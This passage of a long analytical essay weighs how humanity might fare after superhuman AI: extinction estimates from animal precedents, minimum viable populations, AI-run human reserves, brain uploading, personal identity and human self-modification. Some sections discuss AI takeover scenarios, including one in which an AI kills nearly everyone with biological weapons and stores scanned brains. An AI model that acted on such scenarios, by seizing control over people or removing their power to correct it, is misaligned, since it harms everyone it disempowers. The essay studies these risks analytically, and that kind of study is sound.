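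This is a good reply to the comparison with chickens but not to the fate of the megafauna. Habitat loss threatens many animals that nobody wants to eat or put to work, because farmers and builders want the land. AI systems may still treat humans better than this record suggests, since the people who hunted mammoths had no idea of conservation, while AI systems learn about it from human writing. Humans, unlike other animals, can also explain what they want, though people have often done so clearly and still lost their land to others who wanted it.

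### Extinction rates as a forecast

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Freitas-Groff tried to estimate probabilities from the animal record and other precedents. He chose reference classes, or groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and recorded for each how often extinction followed or how much of the available resources the newcomer took. The classes included newly dominant species, other suspected threats to humanity, past inventions and defective products. He gave the most weight to species and called the exercise rough and non-academic.

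Estimates in the species group range from zero to 67 per cent. The highest is the share of genera (groups of closely related species) of large animals that disappeared after humans arrived. The zero is for plant-eating mammals that people introduced to islands, which had no measurable effect on bird extinctions.

Freitas-Groff also considered that humans might be exceptional. He counted eight species of great ape, including humans, and assumed that none of the others had caused extinctions. Dividing the 50 per cent loss of megafauna species by eight gives 6.25 per cent, and by 450 primate species gives 0.11 per cent.

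The result also depends heavily on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of 50 and 0.11 per cent is about 25 per cent, but the geometric mean of their odds, which gives less influence to one very high figure, is only about 3 per cent. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on the method, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 per cent. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI would control are much higher, from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of 16 to 26 per cent. The precedents he chose therefore make AI control look more likely than extinction.

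Dividing by the number of great apes assumes that a superhuman AI is no more likely to resemble humans than to resemble gorillas or orangutans. But people worry about AI because it might acquire the abilities that set humans apart, so the undivided figures seem more relevant. Using other human species as the comparison would raise the estimate further, since Neanderthals and every other human species that *Homo sapiens* met have died out, leaving only some of their DNA in living people. Using mice and rats, which have thrived, would lower it. Freitas-Groff is right to treat such rates as a starting point, because the estimate depends so much on which species is the best comparison for humans living alongside a superhuman AI.

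### How few people would be enough

A minimum viable population is the smallest population that has a good chance of surviving for a stated time. The usual starting point is the 50/500 rule, which ConservationBytes' *Why populations can't be saved by a single breeding pair* (2018) explains. Under this rule, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid serious harm from inbreeding, and at least 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt to a changing environment.

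A population loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation, where N is its effective size. Effective size is lower than the number of living individuals, because some never breed and others have many more offspring than average. A human population with an effective size of 50 would keep about 67 per cent of its original variety after 40 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, while one with an effective size of 500 would keep 96 per cent. New mutations slowly replace some of what is lost, so this calculation becomes less reliable over longer periods.

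ConservationBytes' *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014) assumes five to ten living individuals for each effective one, so an effective population of 500 requires 2,500 to 5,000 living individuals. Smith and colleagues cite a better ratio for threatened animals in captivity, about one effective individual in four, which lowers the requirement to at least 1,900. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* reports a recommendation of about 5,000 adults for any species to survive for a normal evolutionary lifespan of one to ten million years.

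No single minimum viable population applies to every species. Smith and colleagues compare three large surveys with median estimates of 1,377, 4,169 and 5,816, but estimates for individual species varied widely and the surveys used different standards of safety. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012), in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?*, object that researchers often misuse the figure of 500, which concerns a population's long-term ability to evolve. A population below that figure may be in no immediate danger.

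Estimates for humans differ even more, and many come from work on space travel. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 people for a voyage of about 150 years. In 2018 the physicists Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that 98 people could be enough for a voyage of 6,300 years. Their simulation strictly controlled who had children together and how many, while Smith wanted a healthy population that could withstand disasters.

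Scientific American reported an estimate that human ancestors about a million years ago had an effective population of around 18,500. A second article in Scientific American put the corresponding head count at no more than 55,500. The lineage survived at that size but might also have survived at a much smaller one, so these figures don't establish a safe minimum population, although ancient genetics is sometimes used to suggest one.

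A keeper could preserve the species with a few thousand people, or perhaps with about a hundred if it controlled their reproduction. The fewer it kept, the less freedom they could have, because each person's choice of partner could affect the health of the whole population. Zoos transfer animals between institutions to prevent inbreeding, and a keeper with a very small human population might have to do the same with people.

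### Living well without power

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers a large, comfortable reserve with good medicine and few rules a likely result if AI development continues on its present course, but still regards it as a terrible loss. Humans would receive almost none of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach of an expanding civilisation. People who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the ruling machines would lack the matter to do so. A civilisation with such a tiny share would also have to shrink or end sooner when usable energy runs short in the very distant future.

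According to the essay, humanity need not accept such a bargain, because it could wait to build AI until it knew how to keep control. At the rate calculated in the previous section, a delay of 1,000 years would put about one part in 5.5 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach, a trivial loss compared with giving nearly all of them to machines. But everyone now alive would probably die during the delay. They would give up a possible escape from ageing through advanced medicine so that their descendants could have more.

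Even a tiny share of the universe could be generous by human standards. One galaxy of 100 billion stars is one part in four billion of the total, but it would provide 12 stars for each person alive today. People in a reserve would mainly lose the chance to create enormous populations or become immensely powerful minds, and those who wanted neither might hardly notice.

Many people might accept life in a reserve. Almost nobody today has much influence over the direction of the world, and most people's happiness depends more on health, family, friends and interesting things to do. According to The Conversation's article, a quiet village under unseen protection would be enough if a good life means close relationships in a peaceful and sustainable community. People who care more about freedom of expression, or about humanity continuing to develop, would judge it differently.

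Tegmark is less sure that comfort would satisfy people. In his benevolent dictator scenario, many find life pleasant but meaningless, because the AI has already made every discovery and any challenge is only entertainment. This may be too pessimistic, since chess players still enjoy the game although programs play it far better, and most climbers choose mountains that somebody has already climbed. But a scientist who wants to discover something new cannot get the same satisfaction from rediscovering what the AI already knows.

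The stronger objection is that humans in a reserve would depend on a keeper that nobody could remove. Even citizens who never vote benefit from other people's ability to remove a bad government. Without that ability, a mistake in the keeper's idea of human welfare could continue forever. A reserve could therefore count as an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense even if everyone in it were happy, unless the machines' achievements made up for the loss.

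People's willingness to accept life in a reserve would be weak evidence that the life was good, because children born there would know nothing else and the keeper could influence their education. Colonies often sought independence without expecting to get richer, so many people evidently care who governs them. But colonial rulers had also treated many of their subjects badly, which a kind keeper might not do.

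### What would keep a reserve going

A reserve has to survive every year, so even a small annual risk matters. If the chance that it ends is h in each year, the chance that it lasts T years is

(1 − h)^T.

A reserve with a 0.1 per cent risk of failing each year would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000. A typical mammal species exists for about a million years. A reserve would need an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting that long.

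North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is one of the closest existing equivalents to a human reserve. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there by hunting, fishing and gathering, and India forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles. The islanders defend their shore with bows and arrows, but only the Indian government can keep out a determined modern state. India itself sent expeditions to contact them for about 30 years, starting in 1967, and then decided to leave them alone. That policy seems well established, but it is only a few decades old. On neighbouring islands, British settlement and disease reduced the Great Andamanese people from several thousand in the 1850s to about 50 today.

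Over thousands of years, most of the danger may come from changes in the keeper. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a slight concern for humans could last indefinitely if the AIs kept their own values, and those of their successors, from drifting. This would probably take something like Bostrom's singleton, because machines in competition might have to give up even a small kindness if their rivals did without it. The Conversation's article relies more on mutual respect and binding contracts between humans and their successors, but a contract would help only if somebody powerful had a reason to enforce it.

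A reader of the LessWrong essay called the situation a fragile balance, because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. But the range between these outcomes may be very wide. Suppose that keeping people alive would take a billionth of the AIs' resources, and that the AIs would share power only if they cared enough to give up a hundredth. AIs willing to give up any share between the two, a ten-million-fold range, would keep humans in a reserve. The balance would be fragile only if keeping people alive took a much larger share of their resources.

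Population growth could increase the resources needed to maintain a human reserve. The Amish population doubles about every 20 years. A reserve of 10,000 people growing at that rate would have more than ten billion inhabitants after 400 years. The keeper would have to provide more land or limit births, unless people chose small families. It would also have to ensure that nobody in the reserve could build a rival superintelligence, which is why the benevolent dictator in Tegmark's scenario bans attempts to build one.

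Several separate reserves would be safer than one, just as keeping a species in several zoos gives it better protection against fire, disease or bankruptcy. If each of ten reserves had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a century, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. But the failures would not be independent if the same keeper controlled every reserve and could decide to close them all. People who could grow their own food and provide their own medical care would be more likely to survive if the keeper disappeared or lost interest.

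A long-lasting reserve might also change its inhabitants. Smith and colleagues warn that captive species adapt to captivity, and that large, genetically varied populations adapt more readily. These populations are also the best protected against inbreeding. If people who obeyed the keeper's rules were allowed more children, and obedience was partly inherited, later generations would become more docile even without deliberate breeding. A million years is about 40,000 human generations, many more than it took to turn wolves into dogs.

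## Humans as stored or simulated minds

A machine civilisation that wanted to keep humans but not their bodies would only have to keep information, so it would not need farmland, enclosures or breeding plans. It could do this in several ways. An inactive brain scan is a file in which nothing happens. A running upload thinks as a particular person did and goes on having experiences. A reconstruction is a mind designed to match the traces of a dead person, such as letters, recordings and DNA, with guesses filling the gaps. An invented human in a simulated past fits the period but does not correspond to anyone who ever lived.

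Only scans and uploads are made from the person's own brain. All four could exist after the last living human died, so none would prevent extinction.

### Moravec's storage estimate

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec estimated how many people would fit into a solar system that machines had turned into computer memory.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One human mind | 10^15 bits | A guess, which Moravec gave as an upper limit |
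| A mind with its body and surroundings | 10^18 bits | Assumes these take a thousand times more storage |
| A city of a million people | 10^24 bits | Multiplication |
| Atoms in the solar system | 10^56 | A physical estimate |
| Storage in the solar system | 10^54 bits | Assumes 100 atoms for each bit |
| Cities in the solar system | 10^30 | Division |

Moravec's estimate allows for 10^36 people. Only one of its inputs, the number of atoms in the solar system, is based on measurement, and Moravec's figure for it is somewhat low. The solar system contains about 10^57 atoms, but nearly all of them are in the Sun. A civilisation that left the Sun alone would have roughly 10^54 atoms, enough for 10^28 cities.

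Moravec did not explain how he arrived at 10^15 bits for a mind. That is 125 terabytes, which would fit on four or five of the largest hard drives now on sale. It allows about six bits for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, estimates that a running emulation would have to hold 3 to 5 petabytes in memory, 24 to 40 times Moravec's figure. Its author relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for the rough calculations.

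The thousandfold allowance for a body and surroundings is hypothetical, and probably too large for a city, where neighbours share the same streets. The figure of 100 atoms per bit depends on future engineering, but it is plausible because DNA stores a bit in about 30 atoms, not counting the water and cell machinery around it.

Even if these guesses together made the total a trillion times too high, the solar system would still have room for 10^24 people, more than 100 trillion times the present population.

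### Why files need so little

At 100 atoms per bit, the minds of everyone now alive would fit into 16 kilograms of carbon. Adding data on their bodies and surroundings would bring the total to 16 tonnes. An inactive file needs no food or land, and it cannot have children or build rival machines. Its keeper only has to copy it onto new material before the old material decays. Storage might preserve some version of every individual, whereas a reserve of 5,000 people would preserve the species but not most individuals.

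The LessWrong memo estimates that running an upload at normal human speed, rather than only storing it, would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because so much data has to stay in fast memory. At 700 watts each, 20,000 chips would draw 14 megawatts, while a human body needs about 100 watts. Based on the sunlight figures used earlier, the upload would need 35 hectares of solar panels, and the living person would need 50 square metres of wholly edible crops. On present hardware, the upload would therefore need about 7,000 times as much land.

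Simulating humans takes fewer resources than any other way of preserving them only if the keeper leaves most of the stored minds inactive or has far better computers. Moravec was writing about a civilisation that would have such computers. A keeper with worse hardware could run a few people at a time and store the rest, since a paused upload would not notice the wait.

### Replayed history

Moravec thought the concerns of machine minds in the distant future would be as remote from those of humans as human concerns are from those of bacteria. But just as people sometimes look at a particular bacterium through a microscope, a machine mind might recall some event from the human past. If it did so in enough detail, the person it remembered "would be as alive there as anywhere". Some of these memories would be accurate and others embellished. Because the machines' capacity would keep growing,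 he expected even an infinitesimal share of it to be enough to replay all of human history many times, in many variations.

Computing power could not recover details that nobody recorded. A complete transcript of someone who spoke 16,000 words a day for 80 years would contain roughly five billion bits, at about ten bits a word. That is about five parts in a million of Moravec's figure for a mind. General knowledge of human brains and of the person's era would fill in a great deal, but not a private memory that the person never mentioned.

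Replaying history in many variations would not solve this problem either. If a machine is missing 120 independent yes-or-no facts about someone, there are 2^120 possible versions of that person, slightly more than 10^36, which would take up Moravec's entire solar system. Real gaps would be far larger. Most people in a replayed past would therefore be wholly or partly invented, and nobody inside the simulation could tell which.

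Bostrom's paper on the simulation argument estimates how many such people there might be. It puts the computing required for an ancestor-simulation, which simulates the entire mental history of humankind, at 10^32 to 10^35 operations. That looks too low by a factor of about 100. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, his range for the brain of 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second gives between 10^34 and 10^37. The correction hardly affects his argument, because he cites a rough design for a planet-sized computer that performs 10^42 operations a second and could complete even the top of the corrected range in about 15 millionths of a second.

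Nick Bostrom's "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" argues that a simulation of human history could save computing power by including only what people would notice. It could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and fill in microscopic detail elsewhere when somebody looks through a microscope.

If each simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the number of simulated people for every real one is

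f_P × f_I × N,

where f_P is the share of human-level civilisations that ever become able to run ancestor-simulations, f_I is the share of those that are interested in doing so, and N is the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If one civilisation in 1,000 becomes able, one in 1,000 of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations, there are 1,000 simulated people for every real one.

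Simulated ancestors would be rare only if almost no civilisation became able to create them or almost none of the capable ones ran many simulations. Bostrom suggests that capable civilisations might ban ancestor-simulations because of the suffering inside them, learn nothing useful from them, or have easier ways to enjoy themselves. But a single rich enthusiast could run a huge number, so the lack of interest would have to be nearly universal, or someone would have to enforce a ban.

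Even an enormous number of simulated ancestors might include no one who actually lived. They would also be less secure than people in a reserve. Bostrom describes how a simulation's director could correct an error by editing the brains of anyone who noticed it, or by going back a few seconds and rerunning the simulation.

### Scans for study or trade

An AI might store human minds with no immediate plan to run them. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival.

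An AI could plausibly want to scan people, since the scans would be a unique record of the species that built the machines, and aliens might pay for them. Scanning people would also let an AI take over their land for its industry and decide later whether it wanted them back. However, an AI could have any of these motives and still treat the people in its files badly. For example, a researcher could run the same person thousands of times under different conditions and delete each run afterwards.

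Scanning the whole population would be far harder than storing the results. One human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years to scan, according to an estimate in the LessWrong memo, even with faster optics than today's best method uses. Eight billion brains would take about 130 trillion microscope-years. An AI short of time would more likely preserve the brains chemically and scan them later. It would have to preserve them quickly, because brain tissue starts to break down soon after death. Together, the brains would fill a cube about 210 metres on a side.

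According to the memo, scanning also destroys the brain. If an unrecorded molecule later proved essential, nobody could go back to measure it. A stored scan might therefore be permanently useless, and its keeper might not find out until trying to run it.

### How far brain emulation has come

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, known as connectomes, only for very small animals. One is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A newer map covers a male's whole central nervous system, including the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. That system has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

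The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traced most of the connections, and by January 2025 people had checked just over 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals out of neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain.

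A wiring diagram does not show how a brain behaves. The best-known model of a whole fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, uses the wiring diagram only to determine which neurons connect and at how many points. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, explains that another program predicted each neuron's chemical signal from microscope images, and that the model gives every neuron the same electrical properties because nobody can measure them all.

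When Shiu's team activated the sugar sensors in this simple model, the activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, say that the model was right about 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. But its neurons are inactive until someone stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the chemicals that alter mood and alertness.

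In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head, finding food and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model was based on Shiu's and that Eon had not released the new part, which connected the model to a simulated body. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

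Hobbyists later used the male fly's connectome to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The developer of one admitted training it so heavily on a single song that it could not play others. Some projects put a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learnt the game without the connectome.

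Models of larger brains rely even more on guesswork. A Chinese group simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. The group estimated the connections from brain scans that average over cubes three millimetres wide, so the model does not copy any particular person's brain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* says that the accuracy of a model of one person's brain depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure.

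Learning may be the hardest part of a brain to emulate. Most emulations keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they cannot form memories. According to the LessWrong memo, a human emulation of this kind would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. If an upload could learn but its learning rules were slightly wrong, it might remain coherent while drifting away from the original, much as long-term drug use can change someone's emotions and personality.

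Estimates of the money and time required vary widely:

| Task | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Map a human brain at the roughly $100 per neuron of recent zebrafish work | $8.6 trillion | Calculated from Zanichelli and colleagues' figure |
| Scan a human brain with electron microscopes | About $100 billion | LessWrong memo |
| Scan a human brain after chemically expanding the tissue | About $4 billion, or one year with 16,000 microscopes | LessWrong memo |
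| Emulate a human brain if superintelligent AI already existed | About a year or more | LessWrong memo |

Mapping the roundworm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron. The cost per neuron has since fallen, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that it will reach about $1 by 2030, which would put the cost of mapping the connections in a human brain at roughly $100 billion. Reaching that figure depends largely on whether software can replace the people who correct its mistakes. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and checking the results another $7 billion to $21 billion.

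The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulation of a human brain is a few decades away. Any such date is speculative, because nobody has yet faithfully emulated even the roundworm, whose connectome biologists have had since 1986. The memo also estimates that finding out how neurons learn could cost $100 million to $10 billion, on top of the cost of scanning.

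### Whether a copy would be the same person

Suppose the technology worked perfectly. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the person had survived.

According to psychological continuity theories, a person survives if someone in the future has inherited their memories, intentions and character through an unbroken chain of causes. An accurate upload could meet this condition. Moravec accepted a view of this kind and supported it with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace each failing part of an ageing brain with electronics that work at least as well, until nothing biological remains. The patient's thoughts continue throughout, so it is hard to say which operation, if any, killed them. If the patient survives gradual replacement, it seems odd that a scan leading to exactly the same machine would kill them.

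Bodily continuity theories hold that a person is a living human animal and lasts only as long as it does. The philosopher Eric Olson defended a version in *The Human Animal* (1997). On this view, even a perfectly accurate upload is a new person. One argument for the theory is that people normally think they were once fetuses, which had no memories or intentions to pass on. A defender can answer Moravec by saying that the animal died at some point during the operations, although the exact moment is vague, as in many ordinary deaths. Brain transplants are a harder case for the theory. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, most people would expect her to wake up there, but Olson's theory implies that she would be left behind without a brain.

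Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that personal identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, since they are two people. But if only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, and the success of the other can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological connections, which come in degrees and can hold between one person and several successors.

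| Case | Psychological continuity | Bodily continuity | Identity is not what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fatal scan without consent, which someone later runs | The person survives as an upload, in someone else's power | The person dies, and the upload is someone new | Much of what matters continues, for better or worse |
| A copy made while the original lives | Both have an equal claim, so the theory needs an extra rule | The original survives and the copy is someone else | The original has strong connections to both |
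| A reconstruction from records a million years later | Survival only if the records pass on enough of the person's psychology | The person is dead | A weak or partial connection |

In the first case, scanning someone without consent is killing according to some theories and something closer to kidnapping according to others, but it is a serious wrong either way. If nobody ever runs the scan, the person has no further experiences, so the difference between the theories hardly matters to them.

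A copy of a living person is the hardest case for psychological continuity. Its defenders often add that a person survives only if there is exactly one successor. But then someone who expected to wake up as an upload would cease to exist if a technician secretly made two uploads instead of one, even though each was identical to the upload they expected to become. Nobody can currently scan a living brain in enough detail for this problem to arise for biological humans. According to the memo, imaging can distinguish features down to about 100 micrometres in a living person's brain, while mapping synapses requires a resolution of about 0.015 micrometres. But once one upload existed, copying it would be easy.

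The million-year delay in the third case matters less than it seems to. If the machines kept a complete scan, someone who accepts the psychological continuity theory of identity can treat the delay as a very long sleep. Without a scan, the problem is missing information. A mind that matched a dead person's perfectly by luck would have inherited nothing from that person, so most versions of the theory would not count it as survival. Parfit thought any cause would do, even an unreliable one, but a lucky match is not caused by the dead person's mind.

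Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns Parfit's view into a formula. An agent's interest in an outcome is

S = Σ c × w,

where w is the wellbeing of each being that exists in that outcome and c is how much of the agent's distinctive information that being carries. When several beings carry the same information, they share the credit for it. A person and an exact copy therefore have a c of one half each. If either dies painlessly at once, the other's rises to one, and S stays the same as long as both were equally well off. Hendrycks compares this to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact. As the two live different lives, each gathers information that the other lacks, and losing either becomes more serious.

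In the formula, an inactive scan contributes nothing to S, because it has no wellbeing. Running it in miserable conditions makes S negative, so someone whose scan was held by a hostile party would have a reason to want it destroyed. A reconstruction with 1 per cent of a dead person's distinctive information would count for 1 per cent as much as a full continuation.

The formula undercounts the suffering of duplicates. A thousand identical copies in pain each have a c of one thousandth, so together they count for no more than one copy in pain. S measures only what matters to one agent, but a separate moral rule could count every victim. Hendrycks also leaves open whether c should cover all information or only psychological contents.

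### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Even Parfit's view gives people little reason to welcome becoming an upload if the upload would feel nothing. In his simulation paper, Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied the brain's processes in enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron, and says that this is widely accepted. The assumption is fairly modest, since it does not require that anything that behaves like a person is conscious.

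The less computing a simulated person needs, the less reason that assumption gives to think they are conscious. A chatbot trained on someone's diary does not copy their brain's processes at all. Moravec's uploads, which save resources by replacing parts of their minds with simpler programs, would copy fewer of those processes with each replacement.

The philosopher David Chalmers used a thought experiment about gradually replacing neurons to argue that a detailed emulation would be conscious. Suppose that electronic parts with no capacity for experience replace a woman's neurons one at a time, each sending the same signals as the neuron it replaces. Her experience would have to fade or suddenly vanish while she went on sincerely describing bright colours and sharp pains. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own mind.

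The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated fire burns nothing, so a simulated brain need not feel anything. But a simulated calculator gives real answers, and the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like fire or more like arithmetic. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory supports Searle's conclusion. It ties consciousness to how a system's parts physically affect one another, and implies that an ordinary computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran. Hardware with connections physically arranged like a brain's might have more.

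Asking the upload whether it is conscious would not settle the question. An accurate emulation of someone who says she is conscious would say so too, because it would copy the brain processes that produce those words. A patient halfway through Moravec's operations could not settle the question either, because the new parts would send the same signals to her mouth whether or not she still felt anything.

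## Humans who change until no unmodified ones are left

Biological humans could disappear even if machines never harmed or displaced anyone. People might alter themselves and their children until no unaltered humans were left, or they might have too few children to replace themselves. Either could result from private decisions that seem reasonable to the people making them.

### Moravec's sequence

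*Pigs in Cyberspace* describes how humans could be modified in stages. Moravec starts with a harness that lets its wearer see, hear and touch through a distant robot, which copies the wearer's movements. The harness can also let the wearer see, hear and touch a simulated world.

| Stage | Reason to take it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Spend most of the day in robot or simulated bodies | They are stronger and have better senses | The whole person |
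| Connect the nerves directly to electronics and discard most of the body | The original body is ageing | A living brain on life support |
| Replace the brain piece by piece | Brain tissue is failing | A mind in a machine, with a simulated body |
| Drop the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses | They are expensive to run | A mind that still thinks in places, colours and faces |
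| Replace inner mental processes with programs bought from AIs | The AIs think more efficiently | Something much like the AIs |

The simulated body lasts until the fourth stage because people cope badly without sensation. Moravec notes that someone floating in a dark, silent tank starts to hallucinate after about twelve hours. Programs that use less computation therefore have to produce roughly the same experience, showing only the details the person would notice.

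He thought the final mind might be wonderfully clear but "could in no sense be considered any longer human". But biological humans are already gone by the second stage, which leaves little more of the body than Bernal's cylinder did. The later stages remove human psychology.

The motives also change in the later stages. The second and third stages are treatments for ageing, which people might want in any economy. The last two mainly benefit a mind that must earn a living among faster competitors, as in Moravec's market. An upload with a secure income could stop before those stages and keep its simulated body.

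### What happens when constraints disappear

In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Kaj Sotala gave a more general reason to expect such changes. He argued that human nature has stayed recognisable because limits on people's bodies, minds and surroundings allow only a narrow range of lives, and that technology removes those limits one by one.

His main example is a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself. He repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, so the extra length only slowed copying, and shorter strands took over. Sotala reports that the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases, the units of RNA, to 220 in 74 generations. Spiegelman's own paper reported a loss of 83 per cent by the 74th transfer, and the strand of about 220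 bases came from later work.

Sotala thinks people could lose their separateness in a similar way if they could link their brains and copy memories between them. They could also lose their ordinary desires. Someone having a bad day might adjust their brain to feel slightly better all the time. They might then find permanent bliss less repellent and adjust their brain again.

Linked minds might spread because they work better than separate ones, as the short RNA did. But people who were always satisfied and did only the minimum needed to survive would probably lose ground to those who refused the treatment. Permanent bliss could therefore end human nature only if nearly everyone took the treatment.

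A reader of Sotala's essay objected that, so far, as food and shelter became easier to obtain, people have added music, sport and scholarship to their lives instead of stripping them down. The RNA had plenty of raw material too, but Spiegelman's procedure selected only for fast copying. Removing a constraint is therefore dangerous mainly when competition is intense, as it was in Bostrom's scenario of outsourced minds. Sotala doubted, without explaining why, that a singleton could restrain this competition, and he expected humanity to vanish, possibly within his lifetime.

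### Merging with machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a happier version of the same process. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will connect their brains to computers in the 2030s and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, gaining the abilities of AI instead of competing with it. Elon Musk also believes that humans and machines will become one, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink.

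The main difficulty with combining a brain and a machine is that the brain would contribute very little. If the machine multiplied a person's intelligence a millionfold, the brain would supply about a millionth of the total.

The brain would also slow the merged person down. Suppose the machine part does 99 per cent of a job a million times faster than a brain could, and the brain does the remaining 1 per cent at its usual speed. The job would go about 100 times faster than with the brain alone, but a machine with no brain attached would be 10,000 times faster than that. To keep up with such machines, the merged person would have to send less and less of the work through the brain.

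One reply is that the brain could still choose the goals, just as a taxi passenger chooses the destination without driving. This works as long as the machine part doesn't influence the choice, but an implant that selected memories, calmed emotions and suggested plans would affect what its owner wanted. The blogger divergentfractal writes in *AI Will Not Replace Us. We Will Replace Ourselves* that the problem of controlling AI would then move "inside the person". A merger might last among people who valued their brains for their own sake and could tolerate the delay. Under strong competition, it looks more like a stage on the way to Moravec's conclusion.

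### Enhancement in late 2026

Today's brain implants restore lost abilities. Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026 (Tesla Mag, *Neuralink*, 2026) and in more than 30 by November (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, 2026). That month, American regulators let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can provide evidence for approval. The participants will have ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people (Dent, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026).

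Neuralink measures how quickly and accurately people select targets on a screen, in bits per second. It says that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 and that several implant users have reached that range. In a post on 2 October 2026, it claimed a record of 11.32, which nobody has independently checked. Some participants can type up to 40 words a minute, whereas people talk at about 150. The device can transform the life of someone who cannot move or speak, but it offers a healthy person little in return for brain surgery.

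A second Tesla Mag article describes a participant who thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which an AI agent then carries out on his computer. Anyone who can speak can already get much the same service by talking to a phone.

Healthy people can use embryo selection, but it doesn't change anyone's genes. Parents create several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a company scores the embryos' DNA to help them choose one. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, claims an expected gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Choosing the best embryo instead of an average one would gain half of that, about 7 points, or about 5 points with five embryos. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated smaller gains of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

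The arithmetic behind the 7 points is sound. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population and roughly 10.6 among siblings. Nucleus says its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance between siblings, so predicted IQs should have a standard deviation of 10.6 × √0.19, or 4.6 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.1 points.

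The 19 per cent is less certain. It comes from siblings of European ancestry who took a short reasoning test, and it includes an adjustment for the test's unreliability. No study has shown the gain in children, and Nucleus only began scoring embryos in 2025. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers this kind of screening unproven and says clinics should not use it yet.

Even if Nucleus is right, the chosen child has a combination of genes that the same parents could have produced by chance, so the child is still an unmodified human. If every family gained 7 points each generation, the average would rise by 100 points in about 14 generations, or 350 years. But the scores would probably become less accurate as the population changed, and IVF now accounts for fewer than 3 per cent of American births.

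Gene editing can introduce changes that selection cannot. In patients it usually alters only some of the body's cells, so their children don't inherit the change. Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai* mentions twelve people treated with base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA. Doctors treated a teenager with leukaemia in 2022, then eight more children and two adults, and in 2025 a baby with a rare enzyme deficiency.

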